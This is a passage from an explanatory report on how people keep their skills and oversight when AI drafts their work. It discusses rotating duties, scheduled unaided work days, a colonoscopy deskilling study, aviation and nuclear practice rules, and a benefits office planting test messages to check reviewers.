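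*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that designers focus too much on the system's operator, and that people subject to a decision also need to be able to question and change it. In its reply, the chatbot could ask the claimant whether it had missed anything urgent and send her answer straight to a person. This might save the medicine even if the reviewer had overlooked it, but not if the claimant had no power left to charge her phone.

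The case for rotating duties is also inferred. A reviewer who spent one week a month answering the office phone would regain some of the contact with claimants that AI drafts had removed. Rotation could limit moderators' exposure to disturbing material. The drawbacks are extra handovers and less experience in each job.

### Time without the aid

If skills fade without practice, regular periods of unaided work might preserve them. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) tested this idea in a computer simulation. Simulated workers had 92% more capability when they worked without AI one day in five than when they had no required days without it. That figure depends on the model's assumptions about how skills grow and fade, not on measurements of people. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) also recommends alternating assisted and unassisted work, but its researchers had not tested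 this.

The Polish colonoscopy results are a reason for caution about alternating between working with and without AI. Those doctors were still doing some examinations without AI, so if AI caused the fall in their unaided detection rate, alternating was not enough to prevent it. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports critics' objection that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

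Unaided work may help more if people get feedback, since participants in Lend an Ear improved little without it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reports that an aviation regulator encouraged practice without measuring it, whereas the rules for nuclear reactors require both practice and periodic tests.

The benefits office could follow the reactor model by planting a few invented messages with hidden needs among the real ones on unaided days, then showing each reviewer what she had missed. This would also reveal whether she was catching a smaller share of them over time. If she handles 133 messages on an assisted day and 40 on an unaided one, one unaided day a week would cut her weekly total by 14%, from 665 to 572. Unless the office hired more reviewers, claimants, including some whose electricity had also run out, would wait longer for a reply.
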